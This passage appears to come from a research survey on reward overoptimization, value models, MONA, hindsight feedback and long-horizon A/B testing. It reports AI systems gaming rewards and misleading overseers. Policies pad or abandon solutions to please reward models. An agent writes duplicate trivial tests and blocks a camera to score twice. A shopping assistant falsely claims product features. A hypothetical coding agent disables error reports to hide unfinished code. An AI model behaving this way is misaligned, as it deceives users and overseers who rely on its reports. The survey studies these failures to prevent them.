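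The second label is a Monte Carlo estimate of V(s), so a process reward model fitted to such labels is a value model. The two kinds of label can disagree because a correct step may not make success more likely. Mathematics problems with known answers are convenient for testing these models because a program can check the true result immediately.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for high-school students. Skywork, a process reward model, estimated the probability of success after each step of a solution, and its estimate after the last step was the only reward.

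The average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%, or about one of the 30 problems. Read as probabilities, the scores meant that most solutions were likely to be correct, when almost none were. The experiment shows that training can make a value model's predictions almost meaningless, but not that a better reward would have taught this model to solve the problems, which may have been too hard for it.

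Tiwari and colleagues tested what the policy had learned by having another language model rephrase the policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 competition without changing the mathematics.

| Solutions | Average Skywork score |
|---|---|
| From the model before training | 0.246 |
| From the trained model, after rephrasing | 0.472 |
| From the trained model, as written | 0.641 |

Training had raised the score by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 of this, or 43%, which Tiwari and colleagues attribute to style. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but this doesn't mean that the reasoning improved. Accuracy on the training problems stayed so low that much of the 57% probably came from mathematical content that Skywork overrated.

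Adding up step scores can create another problem. Reinforcement learning normally sums rewards, so if each step's score is its reward, ten mediocre steps at 0.6 total 6.0 and four good steps at 0.9 total only 3.6. The policy can then increase its reward by writing more steps, just as an agent that receives its critic's current score at every step can by delaying the end of a task. PURE, a method for training language models with process rewards, uses the minimum step score instead of the sum. The longer solution then receives 0.6 and the shorter one 0.9, and adding good steps can't compensate for a bad one.

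Taking the minimum removes the reward for padding, but it can reward a policy for not attempting the problem. In a second run, Tiwari and colleagues used a process reward model from the Qwen family, which checks for the first wrong step, and took the lowest step score as the reward. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. That sentence contains no mistake for the reward model to detect. An accurate value model would have scored it near zero, because a finished response without an answer cannot succeed.

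### Which errors a policy exploits

Tiwari and colleagues knew whether each final answer was correct, but had no exact score for the reasoning. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can score explanations exactly. The task uses rule-based gates that allow or block an AI agent's actions according to ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. The features can combine in only 124,416 ways, so a program can work out every smallest set of features that determines a decision. The policy has to explain a decision by naming the features responsible, and its true score is high if it names those features and no others.

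Arunkumar and colleagues then damaged the verifier, the program that computes the reward, in several ways. They trained a 4-billion-parameter language model for 150 steps against each damaged version and measured its true score on gates not used in training. Before this training, the model scored 0.731. Where they repeated a run with different random choices, the table gives both results.

| Verifier used in training | True score afterwards |
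|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Missing one of the gate's rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| A language model identifies which features the explanation names | 0.865 |
| Cannot tell some related features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Misreads each feature as named or not named 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Checks only whether the explanation states the right decision | 0.714 |
| Checks only whether the explanation leaves out relevant features | 0.692 |
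| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Checks only whether the named features are enough to determine the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.641 |

The policy exploited the two verifiers that imposed no penalty for naming irrelevant features. When the verifier tested whether the named features were enough, the policy went from naming five or six features to seven to nine, because a long enough list always passes. In the first of these runs, the damaged verifier scored the final explanations at 0.940, while their true score was 0.667.

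Checking only the stated decision caused a different failure. The model almost always stated the right decision from the beginning, so all its attempts at a task received the same reward. The training method learns from differences in reward between attempts, and 137 of the 150 steps had none. Random misreadings weakened the signal without giving the policy anything to exploit, and in those runs the damaged verifier's scores ended below the true ones.

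The verifier with a missing rule gave scores that were much too low, averaging 0.62 and 0.46 at the end of the two runs, but it still ranked explanations almost correctly. That ranking was enough for training, which compares attempts with one another. The language-model judge also did no measurable harm in its single run, but it only identified the features an explanation named. The program still decided whether those features mattered.

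Arunkumar and colleagues could largely predict the damage from a test of the verifier. They wrote explanations with known true scores and measured how often the verifier ranked the worse of two higher, counting ties as half. Across 13 runs, the loss relative to exact rewards was roughly

β × (rate of wrong rankings) × (share of training steps with a usable signal)

where β was 1.81 for verifiers that overrated explanations on average and 0.77 for those that underrated them. For the same rate of wrong rankings, overrating therefore did more than twice as much damage. They fitted this formula after the runs had finished, and its coefficients did not hold up in a second implementation. Verifiers that overrated explanations again did more damage, but the loss from the sufficiency check was between 0.02 and 0.10 in ten new runs, compared with 0.22 originally. None of the explanations they tested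 accounted for the difference.

The test is attractive because it needs no training run, but it detected the padding problem only because the sample explanations included padded ones. Developers of a value model would likewise have to anticipate the exploit and then wait six months for the true scores of their examples.

### Critics that learn from task results

*OGPO* (Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the standard use of a value model. In robot simulators, it used a critic to improve policies that had learned by imitating demonstrations. The critic learned from the simulator's reward, typically −1 for every time step until the robot completed its task. The policies then learned to choose actions that the critic rated highly, while the simulator provided the true success rate.

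Patil and colleagues varied the inputs to the policy and the critic on an insertion task and found that the critic's input mattered more. When the critic received the exact state of the simulation, training worked whether the policy received the state or camera images. When the critic received images, the policy failed to improve or training collapsed. Patil and colleagues suggest that critics learn less accurately from images because images contain much more detail, which leaves more errors to exploit, but they did not test this explanation separately. If it is right, a value model that has to extract everything relevant from thousands of lines of code would probably have the same problem.

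Patil and colleagues kept updating these critics with new simulator results throughout training, an advantage that a critic of six-month outcomes would lack. Even so, the policy could find the critics' errors faster than new results corrected them.

Training became much more stable when the policy learned only from judgments on which several critics agreed. Each critic estimates an action's advantage over the policy's other actions. If all the estimates have the same sign, the policy uses the one closest to zero. If the signs differ, it learns nothing from that action. For example, estimates of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 count as 0.1, while 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1 count as 0. With this rule, policies learned from images on tasks where imitating successful attempts had not been enough. The rule filters out errors that differ between critics, but not errors they share, such as overrating padded tests.

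A proxy can also cause harm by covering too short a period. Bansal and colleagues used a daily restocking score in their simulated produce wholesaler, and 90-day profit fell. Measuring the score more accurately would not have prevented this. They mention the result only briefly, as an early baseline, so it illustrates the problem without showing how large it is.

Bansal and colleagues trained on the final result instead. They restored a recorded business to a morning between day 60 and day 85, let the model run it to the end four times, and gave a reward of 1 to each run that earned more than the recorded one. On a business the model had never seen, its average loss per quarter fell from $5,984 to $4,495. The difference had a standard error of $1,133, so it could be due to chance.

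Using the profit itself as the reward worked worse than using 1 or 0. A run that crashed counted as a loss of $65,000, which made every other run from the same morning look excellent, even if it earned over $3,000 less than the recorded run. Over a few updates, the share of runs that finished fell from 100% to 69%, compared with 94% with the 1-or-0 reward. The final result was exact in both cases, but converting it into a reward still distorted it. The method also depends on restoring the business to an earlier day and playing out the rest of the quarter within minutes, which developers cannot do with a real software project.

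### From preferences to factual outcomes

Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on preferences, whereas a value model for code changes would learn from the outcomes of earlier changes. They distinguish two sources of overoptimization. Labels can differ from what people really want, for instance when labelers choose answers that only appear good, and the fitted model can differ from the labels. Factual outcomes have an advantage over human judgments because they reduce the first problem.

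But their experiment had only the second problem. The gold model always labeled the answer with the higher gold score as better, so no label was wrong by the experiment's standard. The gold score still fell under strong optimization, so replacing opinions with facts does not remove the cause of the fall.

The experiments with Skywork and the robot critics support the same conclusion. These models learned to predict correct answers and completed tasks rather than anyone's approval, but policies still exploited them. But neither experiment measured α or β, so they don't show how far a policy can be optimized against such a model before the true score peaks.

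The exact formulas are unlikely to carry over. Both predict unlimited losses as d grows, but a code change's chance of lasting six months can't fall below zero, so its curve would have to level off. In less extreme conditions, the measured curves may be too optimistic for slow outcomes. The gold score depended only on the prompt and the answer, both of which were inputs to the proxy. The fate of a code change also depends on the team that maintains it and on later decisions that no model has access to at submission. The gold model and its proxies were also the same kind of network, which may have made the gold score easier to predict than real-world events.

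Factual outcomes make some errors easier to detect, because developers can check a predicted probability against results, whereas a preference score of 3 is neither right nor wrong on its own. Tiwari and colleagues could see the gap between score and accuracy because they had the correct answers throughout training. If the outcomes had taken six months to arrive, they would have seen only the rising proxy score in the meantime.

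## Experiments on approval based on judgment and approval based on outcomes

Researchers disagree about what to conclude when policies exploit critics trained on real outcomes. Some would grade an agent's actions by their outcomes, and others by whether an overseer who has not seen those outcomes expects the actions to help.

### The critic as a judge

There is a case for calling a value model a judge. Like any evaluator, it makes errors, and Gao and colleagues' curves show that these eventually do damage as optimization increases. The agent also influences the model's input, since it writes the code, tests and comments being scored. Training on the model's scores still depends on human judgment, because someone must certify the model. Developers choose which outcome counts, and they decide whether the old records resemble the new agent's work and how long to trust the scores as the agent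 changes.

Defenders of value models can accept all of this and still argue that learning from outcomes has an advantage over learning from reviewers' approval. Suppose reviewers approve 90% of the changes that look tidy but skip a certain check, and only 40% of those changes last six months. With more data, a value model's estimate for such changes moves closer to 40%, while a model fitted to the reviewers' preferences moves closer to 90% and so learns their mistake more precisely.

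Later outcomes can also reveal the value model's errors, whereas a second reviewer may share the first one's blind spots. Developers can therefore certify the model partly by comparing its old predictions with what happened.

This reply assumes that the recorded outcome is what the developers want. Suppose an agent turns off a program's error reports in one change and submits unfinished code in the next. Maintainers would soon have found the fault through the reports and removed the code. Instead, nobody notices, so the code is still in use after six months and counts as a success. A value model that predicts this success is correct, and an agent trained on its predictions learns to turn off error reports.

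### Optimizing one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, define multi-step reward hacking as an agent following an undesired strategy that earns a high return, where at least two of the steps are each necessary but not sufficient for that return. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), developed at Google DeepMind, aims to prevent such strategies even when the overseer cannot recognize them.

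Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action a that maximizes

r(sᵢ, a) + E[v(sᵢ₊₁)]

where r is the immediate reward and v the sum of rewards expected afterwards. MONA replaces the second term and maximizes

rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action led to. In the example, an overseer who sees no good reason to turn off the error reports gives that change low approval. The change's score doesn't rise when the unfinished code later succeeds, so training gives the agent no reason to turn off the reports in preparation.

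Farquhar and colleagues state this as a theorem about *control incentives*. An agent has an incentive to control a quantity if it could do better by setting that quantity directly. They draw the task as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The incentive exists exactly when the quantity lies on a path of arrows from the agent's action to something that the training objective rewards. For action aᵢ in a task with T steps, the theorem gives:

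| Training method | Quantities the agent has an incentive to control |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | All states sᵢ, …, s_T and all rewards rᵢ, …, r_T |
| MONA | The state sᵢ, the immediate reward rᵢᴵ and the approval rᵢᴬ |

In this diagram, sᵢ is the state that the action aᵢ directly affects. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the path aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ connects the action to every later reward. Under MONA, the objective for aᵢ leaves out the later rewards, so no path through the later states leads to a term in that objective.

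MONA does not stop an agent from exploiting the overseer's mistakes within a single step, because the agent can still gain by making a poor action look useful. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a single step is easier to evaluate than a long plan and can do less damage, if developers keep the steps small enough. MONA's theorem covers only the incentives that training creates. An agent might still find by chance a multi-step hack in which each step looks good to the overseer, or pursue one for reasons of its own.

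MONA's approval term, rᴬ, has the form of a value function. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if rᴬ equals the expected return after the action under the best possible policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. If it equals the expected return under an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert, by the policy improvement theorem. A value model can supply rᴬ without changing the formula, so MONA differs from training on a critic only in where the approval may come from. "Optimal" here refers to the reward as written. If turning off error reports leads to a higher return under that reward, approval based on the best possible policy will be higher for that action.

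### Trivial tests and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on programming problems, using the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model first wrote ten tests for a problem. A second, fixed language model scored whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the ten tests together covered the problem. The first model then wrote the code, and its main reward was the share of its own tests that the code passed, with a small penalty for long code. Both methods used the same rewards, but only ordinary reinforcement learning also counted the reward for the code toward the decision about which tests to write.

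In ten runs of each method, ordinary reinforcement learning earned more of the measured reward than MONA but did worse on high-quality tests that the model had not seen. After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning responded to a list-sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then a function that returned its input unchanged. Each copy of the test was correct and the rater ignored coverage, so the repetition would not lower the score. The model trained with MONA wrote a function that sorted the list. It had the same rater, but its training gave it no incentive to exploit the fact that coverage was ignored.

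Farquhar and colleagues designed the task to make reward hacking easy to study. Gemini was already good at such problems, so they told it to act as a bad programmer. This left room for improvement but may have affected what it tried during training. The model could also still hack the reward in a single step, by writing code that recognized the inputs of its own tests and returned stored answers. The length penalty, rather than MONA, kept this from earning a higher reward.

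The camera experiment has longer episodes, of up to 50 steps. An agent on a 4×4 grid pushes boxes toward a hole in the corner and receives a reward of 1 for each box that falls in. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box entering. The designers want only one box in the hole, but the agent can block the camera's view with a box and then push two boxes in. Each step reduces the total reward by only 0.01, so a second box always adds more reward than the extra steps take away.

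Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval as the value function of a policy that behaves as intended, and in some runs they added random noise to it. They then varied how many steps ahead the agent optimized. An agent that optimized only one step ahead did not learn to block the camera, and agents with longer horizons blocked it more often. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, though some horizons still gave good performance without hacking. Without approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon, but it hacked less than with very noisy approval.

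In another experiment, training started from a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA replaced this behavior with the intended one. So MONA can undo the hack as well as keep an agent from discovering it. But the overseer's approval in these experiments was calculated from a correct solution, which developers of a coding agent don't have.

### When approval comes from results

Judging each action takes a lot of effort, and a natural way to automate it is to observe what happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by having a frozen model, which training no longer changes, finish the task from the point the agent had reached. They scored the result and used that score as the approval for the agent's step. The agent still optimized only one step at a time, and it could not coordinate with its own later behavior because the frozen model did the rest of the task.

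The task was a simulated review of loan applications in which the final score was highest for decisions based on the applicant's nationality, which the designers wanted the agent to ignore. To test what the trained agents relied on, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in each application. This made little difference to the score when the approval had come from a language model's ratings, but it affected the decisions when the approval had come from the frozen model's results. In the second case, multi-step reward hacking had returned even though the optimization was as short-sighted as before.

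The frozen model responded to the agent's work in a regular way, though it had no goal and did not adapt to the agent. The agent only had to learn which first steps led the model to a high-scoring result. If the score rewards an undesired result, a step that makes that result more likely gets high approval, even if no overseer would have endorsed the step.

Farquhar and colleagues tested how much of the hacking under ordinary reinforcement learning depended on the agent's two steps being trained together. They had a frozen model make the second decision and measured how far the reward fell. Early in training it fell only slightly, so the agent had first learned a hack that worked with a model it had never trained with. It later found a better hack that depended on its own second step. Approval based on a frozen model therefore removes hacks that need the agent's trained second step, but leaves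 those that work whichever model takes that step.

The average score of many such completions is the frozen model's expected return from that point, which is also what a Monte Carlo value model learns to predict. A value model fitted to enough completions would give the agent the same incentive, with some prediction error. In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah rule out step rewards that developers work out backwards from outcomes. Many process reward models get their labels this way.

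The paper describes six sources of approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe.

| Source of the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts whether the action would help if the overseer finished the task | Excludes plans that the overseer could not carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The agent can make a single action look better than it is |
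| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team, makes the forecast | The predictor may foresee a high reward without reporting that it comes from a hack |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator, and the result is the score | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a hack unknowingly |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Prevents only hacks that the simulator cannot reproduce |
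| The task runs to its end in the real environment | Identical to ordinary reinforcement learning |

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second source to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it for the programming problems. The blog post also describes prediction markets as an acceptable source, but the paper warns that an overseer who relies on one must worry about what the market leaves out.

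This list does not include a value model fitted to resolved histories, and where one would fall depends on whose work the histories record. If they record only the work of human developers, the model resembles the stronger predictor in the third row. It has learned what tended to happen after those developers' changes, including how often the changes lasted for bad reasons. If developers keep adding the agent's own outcomes, training moves closer to the last row, with a six-month delay.

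This conflicts with the usual remedy for overoptimization, which is to refit the value model on the policy's latest work. Suppose nobody in the old records turned off error reports, and the value model gives the new agent's first attempt at doing so a typical score of 0.70. Six months later, 90% of the work submitted with the reports off is still in use, so the refitted model scores such work at 0.90. Its prediction is now more accurate, but the agent gains 0.20 by turning off the reports. Developers could measure a better outcome, such as whether the code passes an independent inspection after six months, but first they have to notice that the old one has become misleading.

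### A learned overseer in the camera task

If approval must come from judgment, developers will want to automate the judgment too. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tried this in the camera task, starting with the MONA team's released data instead of repeating its training runs. In those data, the agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases, while the agent with ideal approval never did.

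Heath then replaced the ideal approval with two simple classifiers fitted to sampled steps. One predicted the probability of intended behavior and the other the probability of hacking, and the approval was the difference between the two probabilities. This approach is close to using a value model trained on resolved histories, except that someone must first decide which histories count as hacking.

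| | Ordinary training | Ideal approval | Best learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Intended behavior | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last column is weak evidence of safety. The agent with learned approval rarely accomplished anything, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. It trained for only 1,536 steps, or about 31 episodes if each ran to the 50-step limit. All the runs with learned approval lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Heath also ran most configurations only once.

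The gap between 11.9% and 99.9% is hard to interpret because the classifiers may have given poor guidance, or the agent may have needed more time to learn from good guidance. Longer training could produce the intended behavior, or it could reveal a hack that the classifiers rate highly. Heath also tested only this one small grid, where an exact program can identify every hack. Heath concludes more broadly that learned approval reintroduces the oversight problem in another form, since the classifiers are themselves proxies fitted to limited data.

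### The case for hindsight

MONA requires an overseer to judge an action before its consequences are known. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that feedback goes wrong when it is given this early. A customer who rates a shopping assistant at the end of a chat is rating a prediction of how the purchase will turn out, and that prediction depends on what the assistant said. An assistant trained on such ratings can get higher ones by making the customer too optimistic.

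Liang and colleagues instead ask the evaluator to rate the assistant after seeing an outcome. Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and letting people suffer the consequences of bad advice raises ethical problems, so the outcomes are simulated. A simulated user talks to the assistant and makes a decision. A world model then generates what follows, such as whether the television the user bought has the required resolution, and the evaluator uses this information to rate the assistant. They call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

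The simulation can contain errors, but the assistant has no incentive to distort it as long as the simulation does not depend on what the assistant said. Developers can ensure this by leaving the conversation out of the world model's input, so that the conversation affects the result only through the user's decision. The same precaution would help with a value model for code, which could read the code but not the agent's description of it.

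Liang and colleagues tested this in simulations of shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice. In the shopping task, the assistant saw the features of three products, which the customer could learn only by asking. The customer's true utility was 0 if they bought nothing and −1 if they bought a product without the required feature. If they bought a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price they paid. For example, a customer who paid $1,500 when a suitable television was available for $1,000 had a utility of 0.67.

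The language model Llama-2-7B was trained on comparisons from a larger model that acted as the evaluator. With immediate feedback, the average satisfaction rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. Llama-2-7B had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. With simulated hindsight, the rating was 0.41, but true utility was +0.18. The other two settings showed the same pattern. In the shopping task, true utility was still +0.12 when the smaller model simulated outcomes instead of the larger one, so the method tolerated a less accurate simulation.

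A study with 200 people gave similar results. Half of them talked to a Llama-3-8B assistant trained on immediate feedback, and half to one trained with simulated hindsight. Participants rated their assistant after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement.

| | Immediate feedback | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
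| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers kept or returned the product | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants received almost the same first ratings, so an evaluator who relied on those ratings could not have told them apart. This strongly supports the claim that later facts can expose errors that evaluators miss when they judge immediately.

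Liang and colleagues also prove a bound on how much an evaluator loses by seeing only the first N steps of what follows. The unseen remainder can change the difference in return between two cases by at most

γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. If γ is 0.9 and the rewards lie between 0 and 1, this is 9 for N = 0, about 3.1 for N = 10 and about 0.05 for N = 50. The bound covers only what the evaluator misses by stopping early. It does not cover errors in the simulated steps, which matter more when nobody can simulate six months of software maintenance accurately.

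In the shopping task, the assistant could misdescribe a television but could not change it, so the simulated outcome was independent of the assistant. A coding agent, by contrast, writes the product itself. Leaving out the agent's description of its code protects against flattering words, but the value model must still read the code, and the agent can shape the code to raise the prediction.

### What each approach gives up

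Farquhar and colleagues respond to Liang and colleagues. They classify misleading a customer as a single-step hack and argue that hindsight can bring back multi-step hacks, as their frozen-model experiment showed. They would rather collect judgments made in advance and use other methods to make those judgments harder to manipulate.

The experiments do not settle this disagreement, because each side mainly tested the failure that its own method addresses. In the shopping task, the assistant could not change how the simulator would evaluate later purchases, so hindsight feedback could not encourage a multi-step hack. In the MONA experiments, the raters were incomplete, but the agents trained with MONA did not learn to deceive them within a step. A commenter on Farquhar and colleagues' blog post asked whether training would produce such deception, with actions that look good to the judges but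 accomplish nothing. Someone replied that it is easier to fool a person about the result of a task lasting weeks than about a single step. That seems plausible, but the shopping assistants misled their evaluators within a short conversation.

Approval based on judgment makes it hard for an agent to learn strategies that no overseer foresaw. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA would have had difficulty learning this move, because no overseer would have approved of it in advance. A coding agent might likewise find an unusual design that reviewers distrust but that lasts for years. Rewarding outcomes could teach the agent to use the design, while approval based on judgment would discourage it unless the agent could explain its advantages.

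Relying on outcomes removes the protection against multi-step hacking. This does no harm in Go, because the rules define winning exactly and a strange move that wins is a good move. Whether code is still in use after six months is a much looser measure of success, and a strange change that scores well may be an excellent design or a way of hiding faults.

Developers can compromise by letting the agent optimize over a few steps and using approval for everything beyond them. In the camera task, longer horizons generally made the agent more capable but also more likely to hack. The relationship isn't always smooth. In a small example from the paper, an agent earns 91 when it looks one step ahead but −91 when it looks two steps ahead.

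Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for 2025 systems, for which they thought better monitoring was enough. They recommend it when developers trust neither the outcome measure nor their own ability to detect hacking. A value model doesn't solve either problem, because it learns from the same outcome measure and predicts hacked successes as readily as real ones.

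## Predictions compared with outcomes that later arrived

Simulators and exact graders reveal a score's errors immediately, but they can't show how accurate predictions are when an outcome takes months. The largest record of such predictions comes from companies that run websites and apps. They try changes in A/B tests, which randomly give some users a new version (a treatment arm) and others the current one (the control arm). Some tests keep running long after the company could have made a decision.

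Researchers can take a finished test, hide the data collected after an early cutoff, and predict the outcome from the rest. They then compare the decision this prediction supports with the decision the full data support. Developers of a coding agent could do the same with last year's code changes, scoring each one using only what they knew the day it was submitted and then checking whether it is still in use.

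The comparison is fair only if the data used to fit the model also predate the decision. Hartog and colleagues ensured this by ordering DoorDash's 196 experiments by date. They fitted their models to the oldest experiments, between 50 and 140 of them, and predicted the results of the next 50.

### Two weeks against two months at Netflix

Zhang and colleagues compared decisions after 14 days with decisions after 63 days in 200 Netflix tests of personalization algorithms, which had 1,098 treatment arms in total. The outcome was the average daily value of a metric over 63 days. For each user i, they predicted it from the values of the same metric on the first 14 days, Yᵢ₁ to Yᵢ₁₄:

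predicted 63-day average = β₀ + β₁Yᵢ₁ + β₂Yᵢ₂ + … + β₁₄Yᵢ₁₄

The coefficients were fitted either to the same users' behavior before the test or to data from another test in the same part of the product. The predicted effect of an arm was its average prediction minus the control arm's. An arm qualified for launch if its predicted effect was positive and statistically significant, meaning larger than chance would plausibly produce.

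Decisions based on the prediction matched those based on the 63-day result for about 95% of arms. Of the arms that qualified on the prediction, 79% also qualified on the 63-day result (precision). Of the arms that qualified on the 63-day result, 65% had qualified on the prediction (recall).

A predictor can miss a third of the good arms and still agree 95% of the time because few arms are good. Let L be the share of arms that qualify at 63 days. The prediction misses 0.35L and launches about 0.17L that don't qualify, so the two decisions differ for 0.52L of all arms. If that is 5%, L is about 9.6%, which gives these counts per 1,000 arms:

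| | Qualifies at 63 days | Does not qualify at 63 days |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifies on the 14-day prediction | 62 | 17 |
| Does not qualify on the 14-day prediction | 34 | 887 |

Never launching anything would match the 63-day decision for 904 of the 1,000 arms. The prediction raises this agreement only from 90% to 95%, so precision and recall are better measures of its quality.

Zhang and colleagues also describe the 95% as agreement between statistical conclusions, but that doesn't fit their other figures. About 79% of the 63-day effects and 86.5% of the predicted effects were not significant, so the two measures disagreed on significance for at least 7.5% of arms. The 95% makes sense only as agreement on launch decisions, where harmful and neutral arms count the same.

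Of the arms that would have launched based on the prediction, about 87 by the counts above, none was significantly harmful after 63 days. Even if the launches were independent, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no harmful launches among 87 with a true rate as high as 3.4%.

Zhang and colleagues argue that two-week tests are worth running despite their errors. With a recall of 65%, Netflix would need about 1.5 times as many tests to find the same number of good arms, but could run up to four times as many in the same period. The argument assumes that extra tests cost little and are as promising as the current ones, and that the benefits of separate launches add up.

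### How agreement can mislead

Agreement can be high even when the early metric contributes nothing. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) reports that in 80 simulated tests built from two public datasets, decisions based on early engagement agreed with those based on the later outcome 98.4% of the time on average. But the early metric favored launching in all 80 tests and the later outcome favored it in 79, so launching everything without looking at any data would have done as well.

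Netflix's prediction was more likely to match the outcome because it was an earlier measurement of the same thing. The first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average, so an arm whose users were unusually active in those two weeks by chance tended to do well on both measures. Sigerson and colleagues describe a similar problem in surrogates learned from past experiments. Even when analysts reshuffle users between arms at random, which removes any treatment effect, the early and late differences between arms are still strongly related. Analysts can avoid this problem by splitting each test's users in half and comparing the early result in one half with the late result in the other.

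On the day a code change is submitted, a value model for code has no early measure of the outcome. The equivalent would be whether the change is still in use after a month, which can't be known until then.

The later measurement can also be wrong. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, points out that most changes to a digital product have effects on retention (the share of subscribers who stay) that are too small to detect except in very large experiments. If a sensitive early metric disagrees with a noisy measure of retention, noise in the retention data may be the cause. Chou derives approximately optimal weights for combining the two estimated effects. Under the settings of Chou's main simulation, the early metric gets 93% of the weight when each arm has 1,000 users, but only 11% when each has 20,000. A disagreement is therefore weak evidence against a predictor in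 a small test and much stronger evidence in a large one.

### When the sign reverses

In their August 2026 paper, Sigerson and colleagues report that experimenters from 15 platforms at a workshop considered sign reversals rare. In a sign reversal, a change that helps at first does harm later, or the reverse. The paper cites Microsoft's experimenters, who could not find one experiment in which a significant effect in one direction became significant in the other. The workshop participants thought published work exaggerates how common reversals are, because reversals are more interesting. They also acknowledged that systematic public evidence is scarce, since long experiments are expensive and companies tend to reserve them for their most important changes.

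The experts knew of reversals mainly in changes to content quality, in games that charge so aggressively that players leave, and in pricing tests where customers book ahead. For example, a new pricing rule might raise prices for distant dates and lower them as the dates approach. A test lasting a few weeks would count the lost bookings for distant dates but not the later sales of those same nights.

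*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Facebook gave a random group of users a feed whose ranking formula had fewer terms for quality. The most important of these terms were for clickbait and for "ad farms", pages that exist mainly to show advertisements. After one month, the group was more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more views of posts, and a decision based on those results would have removed the quality terms. After two years, however, the group was less active than other users.

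YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it considered "trashy" or tabloid-like. Watch time had fallen by 0.5% three weeks later, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a group without the change. Sigerson and colleagues add that when Facebook began sending only relevant notifications, time spent on the platform fell at first but was higher than in the control group after a year.

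These accounts are weaker evidence than the Netflix study because Facebook's one-month figures come from an internal document, its two-year result comes from a book, and the YouTube figures come from a quotation in another book. They still show why the length of a retrospective comparison matters. Facebook's two readings don't show when the effect changed sign. If the change came after day 63, a comparison like Netflix's would have counted the wrong decision as correct.

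### Effects that grow without reversing

A prediction of an effect can have the right sign and still lead to the wrong decision. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners of Pandora, an internet radio service, to one of nine levels of advertising for 21 months. The group with the most ads heard more than twice as many as the group with the fewest. Listeners were three times as sensitive to ads as a one-month test would have indicated.

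Suppose that more ads raise revenue per hour of listening by 5%, and that listening falls by 2% in the first month. Total revenue is up by 2.9%. If the fall in listening eventually reaches 6%, total revenue is down by 1.3%. The effect on listening is negative at both points, but the larger fall makes playing more ads the wrong decision.

Sigerson and colleagues' experts reported that when social media platforms change how they rank content, the effect on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the approach is exponential, the effect is at 28% of its final size on day 14 and 77% on day 63. Even the later measurement in a two-month comparison can therefore fall well short of the final effect.

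*Personalizing Ad Load* describes an 18-month experiment with more than seven million Pandora users. The effect of ads on listening took more than a year to stabilize, while the effect on subscriptions took less than six months. Since effects can grow at different rates, developers may not be able to predict long-term results by multiplying all early results by the same constant.

### Biased predictions that support the right decision

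The experts at the workshop found simple early measurements of the outcome hard to improve on, though they judged mostly by whether the early measurements led to the same decisions as the later outcome. Early measurements work poorly for infrequent events, such as travel bookings, and for radically new products. In those cases, a company may instead use an index that, like a value model, is fitted to records of what users did outside any experiment.

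These indices are usually biased. In the 21-month Pandora experiment, many observational methods often gave biased estimates of the long-term effects, sometimes with the wrong sign. Yet experts from two organizations reported that effects on their observational indices were highly correlated with long-term effects, and that the index was useful for launch decisions. A biased index can still be useful because a launch decision depends only on which side of a threshold the estimate falls, and an index that doubled every effect, for example, would still get every sign right.

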